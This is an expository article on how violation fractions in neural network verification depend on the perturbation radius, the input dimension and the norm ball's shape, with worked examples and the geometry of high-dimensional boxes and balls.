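# How violation fractions depend on the perturbation radius and the shape of the norm ball

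## What is a violation fraction, and what must be fixed before one can be computed?

A violation fraction is the share, by volume, of a set of inputs on which a neural network breaks a property it should have. The term comes from neural network verification, where researchers try to establish how a network behaves on every input in a region, whereas an ordinary test covers one input at a time. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call the same quantity a violation rate in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call it adversarial density in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) call it the probability of a violation in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

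The usual setting is image classification. A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes one score per label, and returns the label with the highest score. The number of input values is the input dimension, d. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels with three values each, so d = 3,072, and a 224 by 224 colour image from ImageNet has d = 150,528. Each image is a point in a space with d axes, and altering the image slightly moves the point slightly. The property researchers study most is that the label stays the same for all images close to a given one. The nearby points where the label changes form the violating set.

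Closeness depends on a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Here the change is the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one per input value. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences (straight-line distance), and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. A norm ball of radius ε contains every point whose distance from the original, in that norm, is at most ε. In two dimensions the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square with sides along the axes, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. In d dimensions the L∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, called the L∞ box.

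The violation fraction at radius ε is then

φ(ε) = (volume of the violating points in the ball) / (volume of the ball).

The violation fraction φ(ε) is also the probability that a point sampled uniformly from the ball violates the property. Uniform sampling means that the chance of drawing a point from any part of the ball is proportional to that part's volume. In an L∞ box, this only requires adding an independent, uniform random number between −ε and ε to each input value. In an L2 ball, the changes are not independent, because a large change to one input value leaves less room for changes to the others.

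### An example with two input values

If the original input is at the origin and the network returns the wrong label exactly when both input values lie between 0.6 and 1, the violating set is a square of area 0.16.

| Ball | φ at radius 1 | φ at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Square (L∞) | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Disc (L2) | 0.7% | 1.3% |

At radius 1, the square has area 4 and contains the whole patch, which has area 0.16, so the violation fraction is 4%. The disc has area 3.14 and overlaps the patch in an area of only about 0.022, so its fraction is about 0.7%. At radius 2, both balls contain the whole patch, and the fractions are 1% for the square (area 16) and about 1.3% for the disc (area 12.57). Doubling the radius therefore cuts the fraction to a quarter in the square and nearly doubles it in the disc, even though the network and its mistakes are the same. In the L1 ball, the fraction is zero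 at radius 1, because the nearest corner of the patch is at L1 distance 1.2, and 2% at radius 2.

Verifiers traditionally determine only whether the ball contains a violating point. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard formulation. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample and returns either SAT (satisfiable) with a counterexample, or UNSAT, which amounts to a proof that none exists. In the example, the result depends only on whether the radius has reached the minimal violating radius, ε*, at which the ball first touches the patch. This is 0.6 for the square and about 0.85 for the disc. For any larger radius the result is SAT, whether the patch takes up 4% of the ball or 0.7%.

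A positive fraction implies that a counterexample exists. A fraction of zero does not quite rule one out, as Webb and colleagues note, because the counterexamples may form a set without volume, such as a single point. This rarely matters for ordinary classifiers, because their scores vary continuously. Wherever another label scores strictly higher, it also does so throughout some small neighbourhood, which has volume. A violating set whose volume is positive but tiny is a more practical concern. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues stopped at exp(−250), around 10^-109, and treated anything smaller as zero.

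The two measures can also rank networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues draw two classifiers around the same input. One misclassifies most of the ball, but its nearest error is further away than that of the other, which makes few errors overall. Which classifier is better depends on the use. Baluta and colleagues have in mind randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, so the share of errors determines the result. The nearest error matters more against an attacker who searches for errors, and Webb and colleagues make the same point about their own measure.

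### Ways of obtaining the number

Exact computation is possible in principle for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive units fixes a polytope, a region with flat sides, on which the whole network is a linear function. The total violating volume is the sum of the violating volumes in these polytopes, but the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of units. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed an exact method on a toy parking task with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units. It took over 3,100 seconds for each of the four parking lots, while their own approximation, which aimed to cover at least 90% of the relevant volume, took about one second. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems,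 with no efficient algorithm known.

Branch and bound computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the violation fraction instead of its exact value. The algorithm splits the region into pieces and, on each piece, encloses the network's output between two linear functions. If these functions prove that a piece is wholly safe or wholly violating, the algorithm counts it as such, and otherwise it splits the piece again. The share of the region still undecided at the end is the gap between the two limits. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, apply this method to ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. For one of these networks, they place the probability of safe behaviour between 0.985 and 1 in under a minute. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided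 share ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, though they also stopped refining at larger pieces there. Their inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so these figures are not violation fractions in the strict sense, but the same procedure works for volumes.

Splitting the input box is infeasible for images. Halving each side once makes 32 pieces with five inputs, but 2^784, about 10^236, with the 784 inputs of MNIST. Recent tools instead split on the network's internal units, with one piece for "active" and one for "inactive". Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, compared the two strategies on deciding, within 120 seconds, whether a network keeps its property with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise. On the five-input ACAS Xu problems, an input-splitting tool decided 92% of cases and their unit-splitting tool decided 48%. On a set of MNIST networks, the input-splitting tool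 decided 19% and theirs decided 100%. Their tool also works on CIFAR-10 networks, which have 3,072 inputs, but its success rate falls to 33% on the deepest and widest convolutional network they tested.

These guarantees are weaker for image-sized inputs because they rely on sampling. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each piece from random samples, with a stated confidence above 99.99% in nearly all problems. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that also handles convolutional networks. It constructs polytopes that provably contain only safe points, but it also estimates their volumes from samples.

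Plain sampling avoids the geometry by drawing points uniformly from the ball and counting the violations. The number of samples needed does not depend on the input dimension. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical rule: if n samples contain no violation and n ≥ ln δ / ln R, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a share R of the region is safe. For 99% confidence that violations make up at most 1% of the region, 459 samples without a violation are enough, whether the network has five inputs or 150,528. Lowering that limit to one in a billion at the same confidence takes about 4.6 billion samples.

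Webb and colleagues get around this with multilevel splitting. They score each point by how far the best rival label beats the original one, and this margin is negative as long as the label holds. They draw samples from the ball, keep the tenth with the highest margins, and set a threshold at the lowest margin kept. They then copy the survivors, move the copies at random without letting any margin drop below the threshold, and repeat the process until the threshold reaches zero. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1, so a fraction of 10^-20 takes about twenty rounds. On a benchmark with six inputs, 10 billion plain samples missed the violation in 8 of 172 cases where one existed, and multilevel splitting found all of them. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, with 100 labels), its estimates agree with plain sampling wherever the fraction is large enough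 for plain sampling to measure. For much smaller fractions there is no independent check, and the only evidence is that the estimates settle as the sequences of random moves get longer.

### What one reported number leaves open

To interpret a reported violation fraction of 0.1% at ε = 0.1, a reader first needs to know the norm and the radius, because the fraction depends heavily on both, as the two-dimensional example showed. Volume grows with the radius to the power d, so for images, where d is large, a slightly larger ball has nearly all its volume outside the original one. The radius also needs a unit, since 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Finally, the reader needs to know which share is reported, because some papers, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, give the safe share instead of the violating one.

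It must also be clear whether ε is half the side of the L∞ box, as in the definition above, or the full side. Reading ε as the full side shrinks the box's volume by a factor of 2^d. In the two-dimensional example, the square with a full side of 1 misses the patch altogether, and φ drops from 4% to zero. The literature can be loose on this point. Webb and colleagues define ε as the radius of their ball, but describe the box in their MNIST experiment as having "width ε", with ε = 1 filling the entire pixel space. A box with a full side of 1 fills that space only if the image is uniformly mid-grey. A box of radius 1 covers it for every image and extends beyond it, so ε is more likely the half-width, with the excess cut off.

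The analyst must decide how to handle invalid pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so if a black pixel may move by 0.1 either way, half of its range is invalid. The analyst can keep the full box, cut it to the valid range, or sample from the full box and reset each invalid value to the nearest valid one. With resetting, a black pixel stays exactly black half the time, so the samples are not uniform over any region with volume. On MNIST, where most of each image is black, the three methods can give quite different violation fractions.

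An 8-bit image has only 256 levels per input value, so an L∞ box with ε = 8/255 holds at most 17 levels for each, and one can count the images in the box instead of measuring its volume. Marzari and colleagues define their violation rate as a ratio of such counts. In their example, a network with two inputs on a 101 by 101 grid has 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, or 87.7%. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) instead adds up the volumes of the violating pieces. The two methods nearly agree when the grid is fine. The patch in the unit-radius square covers 4.0% of the area and 4.2% of the points at a spacing of 0.01, but 7.4% of the points (9 of 121) at a spacing of 0.2. A coarse grid also gives more weight to the extreme values. A uniform draw from the whole numbers between −k and k has variance k(k + 1)/3, while a uniform draw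 from the interval between −k and k has variance k²/3, so the typical random change is about 6% larger on the grid at ε = 8/255 and 41% larger at ε = 1/255.

Finally, a reported fraction may describe one image or many. Webb and colleagues plot the fraction against ε for a single image per dataset, because the others looked similar, and in a later experiment report the median over 50 MNIST images. The individual curves in that later experiment differ widely, and one image was still not robust at the end of a training procedure meant to make it so. With this much variation, the mean and median can differ greatly. If 49 images have a fraction of 10^-100 and one has 5%, the mean is 0.1% and the median is 10^-100. The result also depends on how violations are defined for images that the network misclassifies before any change. Such an image violates the property at the centre of its ball and may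 have a fraction near 1 if violations are measured against the true label, but it may look perfectly robust if they are measured against the network's original answer.

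## How does volume grow with the radius, and what can a fraction at one radius say about another?

A reader who finds a violation fraction of 0.1% at ε = 0.1 may want to know the fraction at 0.11 or 0.09. Part of the answer is how much volume the larger ball adds to the smaller one, which depends only on geometry, not on the network.

### Volume as a power of the radius

Under every norm, multiplying each difference by a positive number c multiplies the size of the change by c. The ball of radius ε is therefore the ball of radius 1 with all its lengths multiplied by ε. This stretching turns a small cube with sides of length a into a cube with sides of length εa, and its volume grows from a^d to ε^d × a^d. Small cubes can fill any region as closely as one likes, so the factor ε^d applies to the ball as a whole:

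vol(B(ε)) = ε^d × vol(B(1)).

Lecture slides from Columbia University state the rule for sets in general: scaling a set in d dimensions by ε multiplies its volume by ε^d. The norm therefore affects only vol(B(1)), the volume of the unit ball, which is 2^d for the L∞ box, 2^d / d! for the L1 ball, and π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) for the L2 ball, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. This constant cancels when comparing two balls of the same norm, so their volume ratio is (ε2/ε1)^d.

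This ratio is enormous for image networks because the exponent is the input dimension. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2^784, about 10^236, for MNIST, and by about 10^925 for CIFAR-10. Even increasing ε from 7/255 to 8/255, a single grey level, multiplies the volume of a CIFAR-10 ball by about 10^178.

| Input dimension | Volume factor when the radius doubles | Share of the volume in the inner 99% of the radius | Thickness of the outer shell holding 99% of the volume |
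|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 32 | 95% | 60% of the radius |
| 50 | 10^15 | 61% | 8.8% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10^236 | 0.04% | 0.59% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10^925 | 4 in 10^14 | 0.15% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 10^45,313 | 10^-657 | 0.003% |

The third column is 0.99^d. More generally, shortening the radius by a share h leaves (1 − h)^d of the volume, which is at most e^(−hd) (Tang, 2024, *Machine Learning*, lecture slides), so the remainder is negligible once h is several times 1/d. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, compare this to peeling a high-dimensional orange, where removing even a thin peel leaves almost nothing. They show that removing a peel whose thickness is t/d of the radius leaves about e^(−t) of the volume. The peel contains 63% of the volume at t = 1 and 99% at t = 4.6. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a peel with t = 4.6 is about a hundredth of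 a grey level thick.

An 8-bit image cannot resolve a shell that thin, but counting images instead of measuring volume gives a similar result. Each input value has up to 17 possible levels at ε = 8/255 and up to 15 at 7/255. If every value in the original image is at least eight levels from both black and white, the smaller box contains a fraction (15/17)^3072, or about 10^-167, of the images in the larger one. Nearly every image in the larger box therefore has at least one value that differs from the original by the full eight levels.

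The power law is exact only for complete balls. If the analyst cuts the box to the valid pixel range, some sides grow more slowly. A pixel with a value of 0.15 can range from 0.05 to 0.25 at ε = 0.1 and from 0 to 0.35 at ε = 0.2, so its range grows by a factor of 1.75 instead of 2. A black pixel's range has length ε, so it still doubles. The volume of the cut box never grows faster than the power law, because shrinking the larger cut box towards the image by the factor ε1/ε2 gives a region that fits inside the smaller one.

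### The surface effect

Control engineers worked with this geometry before researchers applied it to neural networks. A controller has to keep a machine stable even though the machine's physical parameters differ somewhat from the designer's model, so engineers ask what share of the parameter values within a given distance of the model meet this requirement. *Fast Construction of Robustness Degradation Function* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2004) defines this share, which equals 1 − φ, as a ratio of volumes for balls in all the usual norms.

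A later paper by Chen, Zhou and Aravena, *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007), calls the crowding of samples near the boundary the "surface effect". A uniform sample from a d-dimensional ball of radius r lies further than ρ from the centre with probability 1 − (ρ/r)^d. With 50 uncertain parameters (d = 50), only about 0.5% of samples lie within 0.9r of the centre.

Samples drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball fall mostly near its boundary, which some see as a defect of the method. If large deviations from the model are rarer than small ones, most samples represent unlikely cases and make the system look worse than it is. This objection is fair when the deviations are natural variation, such as manufacturing tolerances or sensor noise. It is weaker when ε is the limit on an attacker's perturbation, because an attacker gains nothing by staying well inside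 that limit. But an attacker does not pick points at random either, so a uniform sample models neither situation closely.

The surface effect also limits how many samples can be reused between radii. If a point drawn uniformly from a large ball lands in a smaller one, it is also a uniform draw from the smaller one, so one network evaluation can serve both radii. The 2004 paper builds an algorithm on this idea, working from the largest radius inwards. The chance that a sample carries over from one radius to the next smaller one is the ratio of the smaller radius to the larger, raised to the power d. With 100 radii and three uncertain parameters, the algorithm needed between 38 and 49 times fewer samples than separate runs would have. In an example with 34 dimensions it needed about five times fewer, and Chen and colleagues say that the method may not be attractive above 160 dimensions. On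 CIFAR-10, the chance that a sample from the ball at 8/255 also lies in the ball at 7/255 is about 10^-178, so for practical purposes measurements at these two radii test the network on separate sets of images.

### The fraction as an average over surfaces

The surface fraction, ψ(r), makes the dependence on the outer shell exact. It is the probability of a violation at a point drawn uniformly from the ball and then scaled outwards to the surface of radius r. For the L2 ball, this point lies in a random direction at distance r from the centre. For the L∞ box, one randomly chosen input value changes by exactly r, up or down, while the changes to the others are uniform between −r and r.

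A uniform sample from the ball of radius ε lies within a distance of ερ with probability ρ^d, for any ρ between 0 and 1. Its relative distance ρ therefore has the probability density dρ^(d−1). The distance carries no information about the direction, because every smaller ball is an exact scaled copy of the larger one. Drawing a point from the ball is thus the same as drawing ρ from this density and then drawing a point on the surface of radius ερ, which violates the property with probability ψ(ερ). Averaging over ρ gives

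φ(ε) = d ∫₀¹ ψ(ερ) ρ^(d−1) dρ.

To go the other way, substitute r = ερ and multiply by ε^d:

ε^d φ(ε) = d ∫₀^ε ψ(r) r^(d−1) dr.

Differentiating both sides with respect to ε gives dε^(d−1) φ(ε) + ε^d φ′(ε) = dε^(d−1) ψ(ε), and dividing by dε^(d−1) leaves

ψ(ε) = φ(ε) + (ε/d) φ′(ε).

This holds at every radius where ψ is continuous. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* gives both formulas in terms of the fraction that meets the requirement.

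The formula agrees with direct measurement in the two-dimensional example from the previous section, where the violating patch lies between 0.6 and 1. For r in that range, the violation fraction in the square of radius r is (r − 0.6)² / (4r²). At r = 1 the fraction is 4% and its derivative is 0.12, so the formula gives ψ(1) = 0.04 + (1/2) × 0.12 = 10%. Measuring the edge directly gives the same value, since the patch covers two stretches of 0.4 each out of a total length of 8.

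Rearranging the relation gives φ′ = (d/ε)(ψ − φ), so the violation fraction φ rises with the radius when the surface fraction ψ is above it and falls when ψ is below it. This fraction is a weighted average of ψ over all radii up to ε, and the weights favor radii near ε more strongly as the number of inputs d grows. Radii far inside the ball still contribute noticeably with two inputs, but with 3,072 inputs, 99% of the weight belongs to radii between 0.9985ε and ε.

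This makes φ and ψ nearly interchangeable for images. If the surface fraction ψ grows like r^k up to the radius in question, the integral gives φ = ψ × d/(d + k). A surface fraction that grows tenfold between 8/255 and 9/255 corresponds to k of about 20. On CIFAR-10, φ is then 99.4% of ψ, while on a five-input ACAS Xu network with the same growth rate it would be only 20% of ψ. A violation fraction reported at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 effectively describes the network's behaviour on images between 0.09985 and 0.1 from the original, and does not determine its behaviour at 0.09.

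### Bounds between two radii

Some information must still pass from one radius to another, because the smaller ball is part of the larger one. Let ε1 be the smaller radius and ε2 the larger, and let q = (ε1/ε2)^d be the share of the larger ball's volume that lies inside the smaller one. If s is the violation fraction in the shell between the two surfaces, then

φ(ε2) = q φ(ε1) + (1 − q) s.

The shell fraction s can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the limits

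φ(ε1) (ε1/ε2)^d ≤ φ(ε2) ≤ 1 − (1 − φ(ε1)) (ε1/ε2)^d.

These limits can't be tightened without assumptions about the network, because some networks reach them exactly. In an L∞ box, let m be the largest absolute change to any input value. ReLU units can compute absolute values and maxima, so a ReLU network can base its answer on m alone. If a network violates the property whenever m is greater than some a below ε1, then φ(ε1) = 1 − (a/ε1)^d. Every point in the shell beyond ε1 is also a violation, so the network reaches the upper limit. A network that violates the property only when m is between a and ε1 has the same φ(ε1) but no violations in the shell, so it reaches the lower limit. A suitable choice of a gives any value of φ(ε1) below 1.

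The limits are useful in low dimensions but not for images. The table starts from a violation fraction of 1% and increases the radius by 1%.

| Input dimension | Lowest possible φ | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 0.61% | 40% |
| 784 | 0.0004% | 99.96% |
| 3,072 | 5 × 10^-16 | 1 − 5 × 10^-14 |

For a CIFAR-10 network, a violation fraction of 1% at one radius is thus compatible with practically any fraction at a radius 1% larger. For a network with five inputs, the same measurement determines the fraction at the larger radius to within a few percentage points.

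Inferring the fraction in a smaller ball from the fraction in a larger one works no better. Solving the lower limit for the smaller radius gives φ(ε1) ≤ φ(ε2) / q, which is informative only if φ(ε2) is smaller than q. Suppose plain sampling has shown that the fraction is at most one in a billion. On CIFAR-10, a ball with 99.3% of the radius holds less than a billionth of the volume, so this limit allows every point in it to be a violation. Continuous scores do rule out violations in some neighbourhood of a correctly classified image, but the samples don't show how large that neighbourhood is. On MNIST, even a fraction of 10^-109, the cut-off that Webb and colleagues used, limits the fractions only at radii above about 73% of the original, because the ball at that radius holds about the same share of the volume.

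A counterexample in a smaller ball is also in the larger one, and a proof that the larger ball contains none covers every smaller ball. These yes-or-no results carry over without loss in any dimension, whereas the only thing about the violation fraction that reliably carries over is whether it is positive.

Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) prove a symmetrical form of these limits in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*. If the radius grows from r to r + Δr, the share that meets the requirement changes by at most 1 − (1 + Δr/r)^(−d), which is less than dΔr/r. Their bound on the slope, d/r, is half the earlier one by the control theorists Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo. The same bound follows from φ′ = (d/ε)(ψ − φ), because ψ and φ both lie between 0 and 1.

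They use the bound to calculate how closely spaced the measured radii must be for linear interpolation to stay within a chosen error of the true curve. For CIFAR-10, with radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and an error of 0.01, their formula gives about 320,000 radii, before allowing for sampling error. Reusing samples between such closely spaced radii reduces the expected work to less than that of 1 + d ln λ separate measurements, or about 6,400 here, where λ is the ratio of the largest radius to the smallest. A researcher who measures the fraction at eight radii and interpolates between them is assuming that the curve is smooth. That assumption may well be right, but it is based on experience with networks, not on the geometry.

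Even a ranking by violation fraction can change between radii, including in two dimensions. Chen and colleagues compare two controllers for a system with two uncertain parameters, each of which may deviate by up to r. Controller A keeps the system stable for every deviation up to r = 49.6, and controller B only up to 46.4. At r = 48, their formulas give a violation fraction of zero for A and 0.18% for B. At r = 100, they give 44% for A and 24.5% for B. A has an additional way of failing that begins when one of the parameters deviates by 50, and its violations accumulate much faster beyond that point.

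### When the fraction rises and when it falls

The volume of the ball grows as ε^d, but the violation fraction generally does not. If it did, a fraction of 10^-20 on MNIST at ε = 0.1 would become 10^216 at ε = 0.2, which is impossible for a probability. The ball's volume is only the denominator of the fraction. The numerator, the volume of the violating points in the ball, also grows or stays the same, so the change in the fraction depends on which of the two grows faster. For example, if a flat decision boundary passes through the input, half of every ball around the input violates the property. Doubling the radius on MNIST then multiplies both volumes by 10^236, and the fraction stays at 50%.

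The violation fraction φ cannot fall as the radius grows if multiplying any violating change to the input by a number greater than 1 always gives another violation. Under this condition, stretching all the violating points in the ball of radius ε1 away from the input by the factor ε2/ε1, where ε2 > ε1, gives violating points in the ball of radius ε2. These points fill (ε2/ε1)^d times the original volume. The ball's volume grows by the same factor, so φ(ε2) ≥ φ(ε1).

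Linear classifiers meet this condition at every input they classify correctly. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, so the region where one label beats all the others is an intersection of half-spaces and hence convex. A straight line that leaves a convex region never re-enters it. Deep networks may not meet the condition, because their regions can have any shape, and a line may leave the correct region, cross a strip with another label and return. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because some violations may disappear further out without lowering the fraction, as long as enough new ones appear to keep ψ at or above φ.

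The opposite extreme is an isolated pocket of violations. If all the violating points within a large radius already lie inside the ball of radius ε0, then the numerator stops growing at ε0, while the denominator continues to grow, and

φ(ε) = φ(ε0) (ε0/ε)^d.

This is the lower limit from the previous subsection. It explains the drop from 4% to 1% in the two-dimensional example when the square's radius doubles. On MNIST, a pocket that takes up 5% of the ball takes up only 0.002% when the radius grows by 1%, and a fraction of about 5 × 10^-238 when the radius doubles. The network has not improved, and all of its errors are still there for an attacker to find.

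Such a collapse from 5% requires an unusual pocket, however. In high dimensions, compact shapes have hardly any volume compared with the ball around them. A cube whose sides are 90% as long as those of a CIFAR-10 box takes up about 10^-141 of the box. To fill 5% of the ball, a pocket has to reach into the thin outer shell in about 5% of all directions. The fraction then collapses only if the violations stop just beyond ε0 in nearly all of these directions, which is unlikely to happen by chance at a particular radius in a trained network. But a pocket of ordinary shape can account for a fraction as small as 10^-141, and such a fraction may well fall as the ball grows past the pocket.

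Chen and colleagues credit Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo with discovering that the share of safe systems need not decrease steadily with the radius. This matters for a theorem of theirs that links uniform sampling to other kinds of random perturbation. If the probability density of a perturbation depends only on its norm and never increases with the norm, as with Gaussian noise measured in L2, its distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over balls of different radii. When this distribution is restricted to the ball of radius ε, its violation probability is an average of φ(ρ) over radii ρ up to ε, so it cannot exceed the highest of these fractions.

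Bounding the risk from all such noise therefore requires the highest violation fraction at any radius up to ε, which a measurement at ε alone may miss. On CIFAR-10, a network that errs on every point between 0.98ε and 0.99ε, and nowhere else in the ball, has a violation fraction of about 4 × 10^-14 at ε. At 0.99ε its fraction is almost 1, and noise that usually stays within 0.99ε would cause errors nearly every time it landed between those two radii. If violations persist outwards, the fraction is highest at ε, so measuring it there bounds the violation probability for every distribution of this kind inside the ball.

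## Is most of an L∞ box really in its corners?

Almost all of a high-dimensional box's volume lies in a thin shell under its surface, but it could be mostly near the flat faces or mostly near the vertices, the points where every input value has moved by exactly ε up or down. Textbooks seem to disagree about the vertices, but both proofs are correct because the texts use the word "corner" for different regions. Bandeira and colleagues state that most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube is in its corners, while Wegner's *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (2021) states that not much of it can be close to the corners.

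### Two regions with one name

For Bandeira and colleagues, a point is in the corners if its L2 distance from the centre is large. The usual illustration takes the largest L2 ball that fits into the box and counts everything outside it as corner. In two dimensions this is a disc in a square, and the part outside the disc consists of four pieces, one at each vertex. The ball has the same radius ε as the box and touches every face at its middle point. Dividing its volume by that of the box, using the formulas from the previous section, gives

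share inside the ball = π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)).

The radius cancels, so the share depends only on the input dimension. With two input values it is π/4, or 79%. Each added dimension multiplies the numerator by √π, about 1.77, but it also doubles 2^d and multiplies the Γ term by roughly √(d/2), so the share quickly falls toward zero.

Wegner's corners are small cubes, one at each of the box's 2^d vertices. If the box has radius 1 and the small cubes have sides of length δ, their total volume is 2^d × δ^d. The box has volume 2^d, so the small cubes take up a share δ^d of it. For δ = 0.1, they contain the points at which every input value has moved by more than 90% of its limit. At a uniformly random point in the box, each value does so independently with probability 0.1, so the share is again 0.1^d.

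| Input dimension | Share inside the largest L2 ball that fits | Share with every value beyond 90% of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10^-10 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^-70 | 10^-100 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10^-889 | 10^-784 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10^-4390 | 10^-3072 |

*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) reports the volume of a cube divided by that of its inscribed ball, which is 1.90 in three dimensions and over 40 million in twenty.

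Both textbook statements therefore hold for an image network, since practically none of the box is in the ball or near a vertex. Even with δ = 0.99, when the cubes at the vertices cover every point at which all the values have moved by more than 1% of their limit, they hold only 4 parts in 10^14 of the volume on CIFAR-10. This is because a uniform sample almost always has a few values that barely move.

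If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 2% of its limit ε, the change has an L2 length of 0.02 × √3072 × ε, or about 1.1ε, which puts the altered image outside the L2 ball of radius ε. Describing such a point as "in the corners" of the box is misleading, because it is only a fiftieth of the way from the original image to a vertex.

The proof by Bandeira and colleagues also applies to balls much larger than the one that fits inside the box. A ball of radius R cannot contain more of the box than its own volume, and in high dimensions this is negligible compared with the volume of the box unless R is at least about 0.48ε√d, which is 27ε on CIFAR-10. *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (2020) points out that this radius is only about half the distance from the centre to a vertex. The proof therefore shows that nearly all the volume lies more than roughly halfway out, but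 not that it lies near the vertices.

A straight line from the centre in a random direction typically leaves the box at a different distance. It exits when its largest component reaches ε. Among 3,072 random components, the largest is usually about 3.7 times the root-mean-square, so the line exits at an L2 distance of about 55.4ε / 3.7, or 15ε. *An elementary introduction to the geometry of quantum states with pictures* (2019) shows that nearly all directions leave a high-dimensional cube at about the same distance, which grows in proportion to √(d / ln d), and concludes that the cube is almost a ball. But the volume along a direction is proportional to the exit distance to the power d, so a direction that reaches twice as far contains 2^3072 times as much volume. As a result, the tiny minority of directions that point close to vertices contain nearly all the volume.

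### Where a uniform sample falls

In a uniform sample, the squared change to one input value averages ε²/3, so the squared L2 length of the whole change averages dε²/3, and the length itself is about

ε√(d/3) = 0.58 ε√d.

A vertex is at distance ε√d from the centre, because every input value there has moved by ε. The typical length is ε√(d/3). Colour images have three input values per pixel, so d/3 is the number of pixels, and this length is 32ε for CIFAR-10 and 224ε for ImageNet.

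The sample's distance from the nearest vertex is also about ε√(d/3). Cutting the box in half along every axis gives 2^d smaller cubes with sides of length ε. Each small cube has the centre of the box at one vertex and a vertex of the box at the opposite one. By symmetry, a uniform point in the small cube has the same distribution of distances from both. On CIFAR-10, a sample is about 32ε from both the original image and the nearest vertex.

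The nearest vertex differs for nearly every sample, and a vertex chosen in advance is much further away. *Box integrals* (Bailey, Borwein and Crandall, 2006) shows that the mean distance of a uniform point from the centre of a cube is exactly half its mean distance from any given vertex. For CIFAR-10, the mean distance from a given vertex is therefore 64ε, more than the 55.4ε from the vertex to the centre.

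The original image, the sample and the nearest vertex form a triangle with two sides of about ε√(d/3) and one of ε√d. The long side is about √3 times each short one, so the angles are about 30, 30 and 120 degrees, and the directions from the image to the sample and to the vertex differ by about 30 degrees. The sample therefore lies to the side of the straight line from the image to the vertex, by about 16ε on CIFAR-10.

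The values are spread evenly over their range. On average, 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 sample change by at least 90% of their limit, and another 307 change by less than 10% of it. The mean absolute change is half the limit, or four grey levels at ε = 8/255. A sample can still lie in the thin outer shell because that requires only one value within 0.15% of its limit, and a sample has about five on average.

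In L2 distance, a typical CIFAR-10 sample is almost as far from the middle of the nearest face (31.98ε) as from the original image at the centre of the box (32.00ε). At the middle of a face, one value has moved by ε and all the others are unchanged. Wegner also suggests that the volume lies around the middle of the faces, which does not hold in L2 distance, though he warns that his pictures are only meant to visualize the effects.

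### How little samples vary

The figures above are averages, but nearly every sample is close to them. Bailey and colleagues give the variance of the squared distance from a vertex in a cube with sides of length 1 as 4d/45. The small cubes have sides of length ε, so the squared length of a uniform change has variance 4dε⁴/45. A small deviation in the squared length translates into a deviation in the length after division by twice the length. The standard deviation of the length is therefore about

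ε√(4d/45)/(2√(d/3)) = ε/√15 = 0.26ε.

The input dimension cancels, so the spread stays at 0.26ε while the length grows in proportion to √d. The spread is about a fifth of the length with five inputs, 0.8% of it on CIFAR-10, and 0.1% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | L2 length of a uniform sample | L2 distance of a vertex | Angle to the nearest vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.2ε ± 0.26ε | 28ε | 30° ± 0.6° |
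| CIFAR-10 | 32.0ε ± 0.26ε | 55.4ε | 30° ± 0.3° |
| ImageNet | 224.0ε ± 0.26ε | 388ε | 30° ± 0.05° |

The ± figures are standard deviations. The formula ε√(d/3) overestimates the mean length by about one part in 10d, which is negligible for images. It is reasonable even for very small d. For the mean distance from a vertex to a random point in a unit cube, the formula gives 1, while the exact value is 0.961, as given by Anderssen, Brent and colleagues (1976) in *Concerning ∫₀¹⋯∫₀¹(x₁²+⋯+xₖ²)^(1/2)dx₁…dxₖ and a Taylor Series Method*.

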